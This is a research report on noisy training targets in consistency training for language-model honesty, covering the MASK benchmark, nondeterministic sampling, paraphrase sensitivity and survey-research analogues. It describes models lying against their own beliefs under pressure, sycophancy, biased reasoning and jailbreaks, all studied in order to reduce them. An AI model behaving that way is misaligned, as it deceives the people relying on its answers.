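# Label noise from unstable answers when a language model is trained to match its own beliefs

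## How can a model's own answers serve as training targets for honesty?

Large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, answer many factual questions correctly but still change their answers for poor reasons. A model may agree with a user's wrong opinion or, when told to protect a company's image, deny a fact that it would confirm in another conversation. One remedy, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, is to train the model on its own answers. The trainer asks a question plainly, takes the reply as the model's belief, and trains the model to give the same reply when the question comes with a hint or an incentive.

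Using a model's reply to a neutral question as a training target assumes that the reply is stable. For some questions, the reply changes when the trainer asks again or changes a few words, so the recorded target is partly due to chance. Machine-learning researchers call errors in training targets label noise. Here, the term covers any target that does not reflect what the model generally answers to neutral questions.

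A neutral prompt is a question without pressure, hints or a role that rewards a false answer. A pressured prompt adds something to the same question that may change the answer, such as a user's opinion. A model's elicited belief is the answer it gives to neutral prompts. The consistency target is the answer, or the share of answers, that the trainer wants the model to reproduce under pressure.

### Honesty and accuracy

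A model is accurate when its belief matches the facts, and honest when its statement matches its belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty using this distinction. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. The benchmark uses scenarios in which the output could plausibly deceive somebody, but does not test for intent item by item.

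Suppose a model believes that a bridge opened in 1931, when it actually opened in 1932. If it tells a user 1931, it is honest but inaccurate. If it says 1932 because the user is plainly hoping for a later date, it has lied, even though the statement is true. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, includes grading instructions under which a sincere error is not a lie and a true statement can count as one.

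Measurements also show that a model can be more accurate without being more honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between training compute and accuracy, and of −0.60 between training compute and honesty. Measuring honesty only by counting correct answers would have made the larger models look more honest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly reports that newer systems hallucinate less, but that researchers keep documenting cases of strategic dishonesty.

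To train a model for accuracy, a trainer must know the facts, but training for honesty only requires comparing one of the model's answers with another. This works even on questions that no reference book settles and no human grader could check. However, it leaves false beliefs in place. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia learns to say "Sydney" under pressure too, and that target is correct by the standard of honesty. Bad honesty labels are also harder to detect than bad accuracy labels, because a trainer has no answer key for the model's beliefs and can only check more of its answers or its internal workings.

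### How MASK elicits a belief

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The answer distribution is the share of each answer when a trainer asks the same question many times.

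The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has to turn such draws into a single belief. It contains 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. Each item has a proposition with an open slot (for instance, whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was or was not above 5%), the true value, and a pressure prompt in which a false statement would serve some goal. Most items also have neutral questions about the same proposition. One of the six item types omits them because its prompts supply the relevant facts directly.

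Ren and colleagues first give the model the pressure prompt, which elicits its statement. They then ask the neutral question three times, under a system prompt containing only "You are a helpful assistant." For yes/no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details, because a belief should affect more than one answer. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when he asks the way to the capital. A second language model, acting as judge, reads every reply and extracts the value it gives to the proposition. Vague replies get no value. A simple program then compares the values.

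If the model's neutral replies conflict or show that it lacks the knowledge, the verdict is "no belief" and the item cannot count as a lie. On 150 items, the researchers' hand labels for lying matched the automatic pipeline's verdicts 86.4% of the time, so the judge adds some noise even where the model's answers are steady.

The "no belief" rule is sensible for a measurement because it prevents the benchmark from counting an answer as contradicting a belief the model never held. But it also affects the scores. Ren and colleagues' main honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so items without a belief raise a model's score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of items and was explicitly honest on 13.9%; the remaining 73% were evasions, refusals and missing beliefs. Grok 2, a far larger model, lied on 63.0%. Part of that gap reflects how many items each model had a belief about.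 The benchmark therefore also has a normalised score that leaves out items without a belief, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one model, uses both scores. The negative correlation between computing power and honesty is weaker with the normalised score, but it remains.

Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues take as support for saying that models have beliefs. But how strict the checks are is a choice. Three repeats is a small sample, and Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a UK government implementation of the benchmark, lets users change the number from its default of three. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead takes five samples at temperature 1 and looks for a stance that the model states consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

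### From a belief to a training target

MASK measures honesty but does not train models. Consistency training, the training method that fits it, came a year earlier from work on a different problem. It trains a model to give similar answers to related prompts, using the model's own outputs or internal activations as the target. This can be done with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows a model prompts with finished responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

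In March 2024 Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, set out the version on which much later work builds. They wanted to stop models from writing plausible reasoning in support of whatever answer the prompt happened to favour. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model without any hint, ask it to reason step by step, and sample one response at temperature 1.
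2. Add a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that a certain option seems right. The researchers picked the option at random, so the hint was sometimes correct and the model had no reason to learn to contradict it.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the response from step 1 when it sees the prompt from step 2.

Let x be the neutral prompt, x′ the pressured prompt, and p₀ the model before training. The trainer samples one response y from p₀(y | x), then trains the model p to minimize −log p(y | x′). The response y has the same weight in this loss whether it is right or wrong, and whether the original model would give that answer 95% of the time or barely more than half the time.

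Chua and colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10,000 prompt-response pairs, half of them with written reasoning, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model would keep following requests. They measured the effect on question sets not used in training. Using an answer key, which played no part in the training, they gave hints only towards wrong options and counted how much more often the model chose the hinted option than it did without the hint. Before training, a user's suggestion made the model choose the hinted wrong option 23 percentage points more often. After training, the increase was 3 points, a reduction of 86%. On eight kinds of bias absent from training, including misleading worked examples and the question "Are you sure?", the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, a 37% reduction.

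Some of this reduction came from further training alone. A control model fine-tuned on its own neutral answers to neutral prompts showed reductions of 28% and 12%. The rest came from pairing the neutral answer with the pressured prompt, which had a large effect on the bias targeted in training. The effect on other biases was uneven, and the training did almost nothing on a task where the model compares two texts and tends to favour one position.

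Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user against the evidence, in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model then near the frontier. They generated fresh targets from the model to be trained and made one pass of supervised fine-tuning over the data. The rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 86.0% to 89.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, slipped from 90.3% to 89.1%. Smaller models gained more, with Gemma 3 4B rising from 62.1% to 74.0% on avoidance. The best argument for drawing targets from the model itself is the team's comparison with targets from another model. When they trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, avoidance fell to 81.4% and the MMLU score to 66.4%.

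The same team also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words, which worked about equally well against sycophancy. Both variants assume, as Irpan and colleagues state, that the model behaves well on the neutral prompt. For their work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful compliance, they kept only cases where the model had refused the plain request. If the model behaves badly on the neutral prompt, the training spreads that behaviour. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a study in which the training made existing misalignment worse.

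*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent variant that doesn't use a sampled target. The model under training answers the pressured prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the neutral prompt, supplies a probability for each token in that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. Across three models, the rate of sycophantic answers was 15.4% without training, 11.2% with supervised fine-tuning and 8.1% with this method. The frozen copy still sees only one wording of the neutral prompt.

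The studies above targeted sycophancy, biased reasoning and jailbreaks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the idea to honesty as MASK defines it, using the small model Gemma-2-2B. They compared training methods proposed by human researchers with methods from AI agents. For this problem, the best proposal of each kind trained the model towards its own neutral answers, but the two handled unstable answers very differently. The human plan called for two or three phrasings of each question and about five samples per item, and kept an item only if nearly all samples agreed with one another and with the published answer. The AI agents' method took a single greedy answer per prompt, and its write-up describes no test of whether that answer stays the same when the prompt is rephrased. The agents' method closed 82%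 of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect ones, more than the human plan did.

We can't safely conclude that unstable answers do no harm. The method differed from the human plan in several other ways, and some of its questions were about capitals, currencies and chemical symbols, on which even a small model probably seldom wavers. The human plan also has a weakness. Like *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which discards every question the model answers falsely, it brings back the answer key. This makes the labels cleaner but limits the method to questions that somebody can already answer.

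### Four questions

The rest of this report uses four invented yes/no questions as examples. For each question, the table shows the share of "yes" among a model's answers to neutral prompts, under two wordings with the same meaning. The last column pools equal numbers of answers from each wording.

| Question | First wording | Second wording | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (stable) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
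| L (leaning) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| U (unsettled) | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| W (wording-dependent) | 90% | 20% | 55% |

S, L and U keep their shares under any wording, so their answers vary only through random sampling. W's shares change with the wording, and real models have questions like it. Chua and colleagues put ten paraphrases of each of several hundred questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo with greedy decoding, which removes random sampling, and the answers still varied across paraphrases. They measured the spread as entropy, which is zero when all answers agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits before they trained the model to resist hints and 1.10 after, so the training had not made its neutral answers any steadier.

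Suppose a trainer runs the three-step recipe on the four questions, with one sample for each. The target for S is almost certainly "yes". The target is "no" three times in ten for L and nearly half the time for U. For W, it depends mostly on which wording the trainer used. More samples would help with L. But pooled over both wordings, U and W look identical at 55% "yes", even though the model strongly favors one answer to W under each wording. MASK's three repeats would often reveal that the model's answer to U is unstable. With W's first wording, they would usually miss the conflict, so detecting it would depend on the indirect questions.

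Even if the trainer knew all these percentages, the right target would not be obvious. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent which gives some probability to several answers can interpret a question as a request for the answer it believes, if there is one, or for its degree of confidence in each. On S, the two readings lead to nearly the same reply. On U, the first might call for "I have no settled view" and the second for "55% yes", but the recipe records a flat "yes" or "no" and trains the model to give that answer.

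## Why do neutral answers change, and by how much?

A model's neutral answer can change even without pressure. Part of the change comes from random token sampling, and a little comes from numerical rounding. The rest depends on the trainer's choices, such as the wording of the question, the order of the options and the program that reads the reply.

Most studies of this variation measure accuracy, which can miss instability. A model that always gives the same wrong date gets the same score as one that gives a different wrong date each time.

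### Random sampling

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question of a general-knowledge exam ten times in the same words. They counted a question as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table shows the share of consistent questions for four of their models.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
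|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before instruction training | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The last column matters most here because the three-step recipe of Chua and colleagues samples its targets at temperature 1. At that temperature, the 8-billion-parameter instruct model gave inconsistent answers to half the questions. Its average accuracy changed much less, from 64.5% at the lowest temperature to 61.6% at the highest. Accuracy also varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs, because changes from right to wrong on some questions cancelled changes from wrong to right on others.

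Larger and newer models give more consistent answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, sampling five answers per question. Each model gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of the questions. Using GPT-5's majority answer instead of its first one corrected only 18 of its 1,037 answers. On a separate official test, the few mistakes were identical in all five samples, so voting couldn't correct them.

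Not all 2026 models answer consistently. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict ten times, at temperature 0.2, how a described person would answer a survey. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both survey items, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. These scores are only indirect evidence about the models' own beliefs, because the models were predicting someone else's opinion. But 0.60 is low for a temperature at which sampling adds little randomness.

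Sampling noise therefore looks minor for the largest recent models on exam questions, but it is a serious problem for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers often use models of this size to test consistency training because training them takes little compute.

### Rounding differences at temperature 0

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. Computers round every intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the chips split up the additions. If the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability,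 the small difference can determine which one is chosen, and everything after that token can differ.

The post describes sending a large Qwen model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions don't conflict. Counting different texts can therefore greatly overstate how often a model's answer changes. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on the raw text and on the extracted answers separately. They still found that accuracy varied by up to 15% over ten runs that should have been identical.

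Long reasoning makes the problem worse because it gives rounding errors more chances to change the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a mathematics contest, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was 9.15 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning and 1.71 points for a model of the same size without long reasoning. The contest has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviations were 1.04 and 0.83 points respectively. At one place where two runs split, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other had the two words within 0.01 points of each other. Computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit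 removed almost all of the variation.

Rounding can also change a model after training. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, and compared running them separately with merging them into the model's 16-bit weights. The two versions should behave identically, but they gave the same answer on 92.4% to 99.1% of test prompts, and 48 of 51 trained models fell outside the tolerance the team had set in advance.

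Trainers can remove the effect of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that does this but runs about 34% slower. The slowdown is probably seldom worthwhile for one-word factual answers, because rounding matters only when two answers are nearly tied. Reproducible answers also don't show that the model has a settled belief. On the unsettled question U from the earlier table, where 55% of answers are "yes", a reproducible system at temperature 0 would return "yes" every time.

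### Paraphrase

A model computes its answer from every token in the prompt, so two wordings with the same meaning lead to different computations and can produce different answers.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models answer differently when a question is reworded. The team had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite questions about facts and mathematics, discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that had changed the meaning. Human annotators judged that 92–98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. Thirteen models then answered the questions at temperature 0. Accuracy typically changed by 5 points or less, but for up to 23% of questions the most common grade across the paraphrases (right, wrong or not attempted) differed from the grade on the original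 wording. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting grades.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the model that Chua and colleagues trained. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, taking the majority verdict over paraphrases changed its accuracy by only 2.3 points, even though 39.8% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts. That percentage may understate the noise in an honesty label, because two different wrong answers to the same question are both marked "wrong" and so count as agreement.

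Measuring how much rewording adds to sampling noise requires a comparison in which the wording stays the same. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) comes close by comparing full rewrites with prompts whose sentences are only shuffled. The prompts list who stands in front of whom and ask about two of the people. A full rewrite also shuffles the sentences, and may change "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, gave matching answers to the original and the full rewrite in 85.7% of pairs. Full rewriting lowered its agreement by 9.7 points more than shuffling did, and GPT-4.1's by 12.4 points more. The models answered with random sampling in both cases, so sampling alone can't explain the difference. However, models must work out the answers to these puzzles, and their answers about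 remembered facts may be steadier.

Reasoning before answering makes answers to such puzzles much more consistent. GPT-5.4 gave matching answers in 79.2% of pairs with no reasoning and 99.4% with high reasoning effort. On separate, much longer puzzles with 2,048 people, agreement was 67% even at high effort.

Some rewrites are harder for models than others. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested changes ranging from the passive voice, which most models handled easily, to double negatives. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but its consistency score across all the rewrites was only 60.3%, rising to 85.4% with reasoning. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% for consistency. Reasoning didn't improve its overall score, although it reached 97.7% when questions about words like "all" and "some" were left out.

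*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five families of recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave both versions the same moral verdict in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, with or without reasoning. Ten pairs is too few to rule out a disagreement rate of 20%. But together with the easy passive rewrites, the result suggests that current models mostly answer consistently when only the wording changes, and less consistently when the rewrite adds a step of logic. A trainer who asks both "Was the poverty rate above 5%?" and "Is it false that the poverty rate was above 5%?" can expect some conflicts that have little to do with what the model knows about poverty.

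### Option order and favourite answers

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the letters and positions of the options as well as their content. Gupta and colleagues found that after one form of consistency training, the small model Gemma-2-2B answered D on 54% of questions that contained no hint. After the other forms, the most common letter made up at most about a third of the answers.

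Repeating a question doesn't reveal a model's preference for one option letter. If a model picks D whenever it doesn't know, it gives the same answer every time the options are in the same order, and so looks certain. If the trainer shuffles the four options before each attempt, the model picks any particular answer only one time in four. Pinhanez and colleagues repeated identical prompts in their tests, so some of the questions they counted as consistent may reflect a favourite letter.

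Yes/no questions have the same problem. When Jiang and Zhai described their puzzles with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original prompts, although "no" was correct for half of them. A model that said "yes" 78% of the time whatever the question would agree with itself on 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of pairs. Jiang and Zhai correct for this with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

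where the expected agreement comes from the model's overall share of "yes", as in the sum above. The small model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75.3% of pairs with eight people, which looks respectable, but its κ averaged over all puzzle lengths was zero. Two-thirds agreement on yes/no questions can therefore mean nothing more than a habit of saying "yes".

### Answer format and system prompt

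Sclar and colleagues (2023), cited by Faghih and colleagues, found that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The honesty benchmark *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that varies only the separators, spaces and capital letters in a prompt, and it scores a model as less honest if its accuracy varies more. MASK records inconsistent answers as a missing belief, which fits training better because a model that changes its answer over a missing space hasn't lied.

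The reply format can also change the answer. If the prompt asks for a single letter, or a JSON object (a structured record that software can read) with only an answer field, the model must answer before writing any reasoning. Free text lets it reason first. The gains from reasoning for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini suggest how much answers with and without reasoning can differ on logical questions. Pinhanez and colleagues also cite earlier work that found low consistency between models' multiple-choice and open-ended answers. A trainer who takes the target from a reasoned reply and then trains on prompts that ask for only a letter may be mixing two different answers.

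The system prompt, which developers place before the conversation, is easy to overlook because the user never sees it. Ren and colleagues kept theirs fixed when they asked for beliefs. When they added an instruction to be honest before the pressure prompts, the honesty score rose by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. A system prompt can therefore change answers under pressure, but this experiment did not measure how much it changes neutral answers. The system prompt can also change by accident. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama conversations inserts a short system block, which another team's code for the same training method left out.

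### Language

Training data covers most facts far more in some languages than in others, so a model may answer a question reliably in English but not in Swahili. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rank the possible answers to a question in English and in other languages, with a score of 100 meaning identical rankings. For five models before consistency training, the scores ran from 61 to 76 on a multiple-choice exam and from 39 to 42 on simple factual statements such as "The capital of Italy is".

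The team also let models reason before answering in English and Chinese. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 68.9% of exam questions right in both languages, counting only those it got right in at least one. For school mathematics the figure was 84.7%. These are among the largest differences in this section, but not all of them are faults. Liu and colleagues point out that the right answer to some questions depends on the culture in which they are asked.

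### How much of the variation comes from bad scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. Many multiple-choice evaluations compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of letting it write a reply. This can give a misleading result if the format leads the model to phrase its answer differently. In other evaluations, a program looks for an exact string and rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

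Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates at temperature 0. Under the rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science exam ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged the full replies instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92. These results are a reason to doubt any large swing in accuracy attributed to formatting alone, including the older figure of 76 points, until someone has read the replies.

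The objection applies less to honesty labels, because individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Replies to all 12 templates got the same mark, right or wrong, on 88% of the SimpleQA questions but only 52% of the questions in a graduate-level science test, and on 73% overall. This criterion is strict, since one differing mark out of 12 is enough to fail it. Still, on about a quarter of the questions, the choice of template could determine whether the model answered correctly.

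The 88% for SimpleQA counts verdicts that stayed the same, so it may overstate how stable the answers were. The replies came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered only about 16% of the questions correctly in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. Most of the steady verdicts must therefore have been "wrong", and the model may have given different wrong answers each time. Faghih and colleagues used free-form answers and treated equivalent numbers as equal, so rigid scoring can't easily explain the conflicts they found either.

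### Misread answers

Scoring errors can affect training as well as evaluation. If the program that reads neutral answers makes the same mistakes, the training targets will contain them.

Gupta and colleagues found such a mistake in their own work. To save time, they had read each answer from the first output token by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on. But Llama often answers "(B)", and their program ignored the single token that combines the bracket and letter. The letter it read differed from the written answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original model, 19.7% after the standard form of consistency training, and 11.6% after a form that matches internal activations. Because of this error, one kind of training seemed to make the model follow unfamiliar hints more often. The effect disappeared once the team read the written answers.

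Only the original model's figure applies to making labels, because the targets come from the model before training. The larger figures show that a method of reading answers can work tolerably before training and fail afterwards, so checking it only at the start isn't enough. Another program in the study went wrong when prompts contained worked examples, because the models often answered the examples before the real question and the program recorded the first answer in the output.

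Using a language model as the reader avoids most problems of this kind but adds some noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small GPT models pick the better of two replies repeatedly, with nothing changed between runs. They reversed their own verdicts about 14% of the time on average. Their verdicts never changed on many of the 29 tasks, but were close to random on a few. Choosing the better reply is harder than extracting a date from a sentence, so the 14% figure probably overstates the noise for factual answers. When Hua and colleagues replaced one judge with another, every model's average accuracy changed by less than a point. The imperfect match between MASK's automatic and hand labels is a more cautious guide, since its judge has to interpret longer and more evasive replies.

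### Larger models are steadier

Larger models passed the belief checks of Ren and colleagues more often. This may be because larger models know more facts and so guess on fewer questions, and they may also answer more consistently on the questions they do know. A pass rate doesn't separate these two explanations.

Newer measurements show the same trend. Jiang and Zhai compared three pairs of a larger and a smaller model using two vocabularies, and the larger model was more self-consistent in all six comparisons. With "front" and "behind", for example, self-consistency was 85.7% for GPT-5 and 67.1% for GPT-5-mini. In the table above, Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters differ by 44 points at temperature 1.

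Training matters as well as size. The same table shows that instruction training alone took an 8-billion-parameter model from 11% to 50% at temperature 1. o4-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 96.9% for consistency in the tests with logical rewrites, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6%.

Consistency also grows faster than accuracy. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98% of the exam questions and right on about 80%, so it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time on about 18% of them. Those wrong answers can still serve as honesty labels if they also stay the same when the question is reworded.

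### What more samples can and can't average out

Sampling noise shrinks as the trainer asks again. The effect of a particular wording doesn't, because every repeat uses the same words. Let p_w be the share of "yes" answers under wording w. If the trainer picks m wordings at random and takes k samples from each, the variance of the measured share of "yes" is

V/m + A/(mk),

where V is the variance of p_w across wordings and A is the average of p_w(1 − p_w), the sampling noise within a wording. Taking more samples per wording reduces only the second term.

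In the wording-dependent question W, 90% of answers are "yes" under one wording and 20% under the other. Suppose half of all possible wordings behave like the first and half like the second. Then V is 0.1225 and A is 0.125. An estimate from a hundred samples of one random wording has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points around the true average of 55%. Taking one sample from each of ten random wordings reduces that to 16 points, with a tenth as many samples. For question U, where the wording makes no difference, V is zero, and a hundred samples from one wording give a standard deviation of 5 points.

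Option order, answer format, system prompt and language behave like wording in this formula. Their effects stay fixed until the trainer varies them, so a hundred identical repeats will only make the result look more certain. Neither repeats nor paraphrases remove a systematic reading error, because a program that can't recognise "(B" will miss it every time. Rounding differences average out only if the repeats run on different machines or on a server whose load changes.

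Temperature 0 removes only the randomness of sampling. A single answer at that setting still carries the full effect of the wording, order and format the trainer happened to choose. The AI agents' method that Chen and colleagues tested uses such an answer.

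## Does an unstable answer express a belief at all?

Repeating a question and varying its wording gives a trainer a better estimate of the answer distribution but doesn't show what the model believes. If 70% of a model's neutral answers are "yes", there are at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different label.

On the fixed-belief reading, the model believes one answer, but chance or awkward wording sometimes makes it give the other. The variation is measurement error, so the trainer should average more answers. On the confidence reading, the model has a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and its changing answers reflect that confidence, so the target should be a probability. On the no-belief reading, nothing in the model settles the question and it makes up an answer when asked, so any answer would be the wrong target.

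The table applies these readings to the three unstable questions introduced earlier.

| Reading | L (70% "yes") | U (55% "yes") | W (90% or 20% "yes", depending on wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief | "Yes" | Probably "yes" | "Yes" or "no", depending on which wording misleads the model |
| Degree of confidence | About 70% | About 55% | No single figure, unless the wordings mean different things to the model |
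| No belief | No target | No target | No target |

On the fixed-belief reading, averaging works well for L because the model answers "yes" far more often than "no". For U, the trainer needs about 270 samples for a 95% chance that the majority matches the answer the model gives more often in the long run. For W, averaging can produce the wrong label. If the first wording misleads the model, its belief is "no", even though 55% of the pooled answers are "yes".

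The confidence reading has a different problem because the share of "yes" answers may not equal the model's confidence. A model that is 70% confident the answer is "yes", and always gives the answer it considers more likely, will say "yes" every time. The 95% on question S could come from a model that is only 70% confident but nearly always gives the answer it considers more likely.

The simplest no-belief reading, that the model in effect tosses a coin, doesn't fit W. Two tosses of the same coin disagree at most half the time on average, however biased the coin is. Two answers to U disagree 49.5% of the time, which is close to that limit. But when W is asked once in each wording, the answers disagree 74% of the time. The wording must be affecting the model's answers, whether or not it has a belief about the subject.

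### The same dispute in survey research

Political scientists have faced the same problem with people, who also change their answers when an interviewer repeats a question. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

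People's answers in the first and second interviews predicted their answers in the third about equally well. If their views had drifted, the second interview would have been the better predictor, so ordinary changes of mind couldn't easily explain the pattern. Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which some people hold a view that never changes and everybody else answers at random. If 30% of people hold fixed views and the other 70% choose between two sides at random, 65% will take the same side twice. The model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

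Later researchers called the random answers "nonattitudes". Converse wanted analysts to set aside people who had no view on an issue, much as MASK sets aside items with a "no belief" verdict. He also noted that some people who answer at random will look perfectly stable by luck. A quarter of people who answer by tossing a coin will give the same answer three times in a row. A question like U would appear settled in about 26% of sets of three repeats.

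In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen instead attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions and response options. He reached this fixed-belief reading by modeling how people answer such questions and applying the model to the main earlier study. In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), Pierce and Rose had also rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that a person can have an attitude and still vary in how they report it.

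Converse had some evidence that the questions were not the only cause of unstable answers. People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question on that issue. A trainer can make a similar comparison between topics. If a model gives steady answers about capital cities but unsteady ones about treaty dates when asked with the same question template, the template is unlikely to be the only cause.

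In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) objected to both accounts, arguing that most people neither hold a fixed position nor answer at random. Instead, people have many considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side of an issue, and usually have some on each side. A question brings a few of these to mind, and people base their answer on those. Which ones come to mind depends on chance, recent events and the preceding questions.

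This explains why context can change answers so much. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question presumably made them think about fairness.

*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) provides more direct evidence, using a pilot survey to examine what people were thinking when they answered. Interviewers asked several hundred people about three policies and recorded the reasons that came to mind. About 40% of people gave reasons on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did over two interviews a month apart.

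When this account is applied to language models, L is a question on which most of the relevant considerations favour "yes", and U is one on which they are nearly balanced. W's two wordings raise different considerations, so the account fits W much better than coin-tossing does. On this account, the confidence and no-belief readings are also harder to tell apart than they first seem, because a stable mixture of considerations would produce a stable share of "yes" answers even if the model had no stored answer.

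Survey researchers still disagree about whether unstable answers show a lack of real views. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. They also tested improved wordings of four questions from a major election survey, and none significantly changed the rate. They conclude that neither missing preferences nor flawed questions explain most of the instability, and attribute much of it to randomness in human decisions. If so, a person can have a real preference and still answer inconsistently, so a changed answer is only weak evidence that they have no view.

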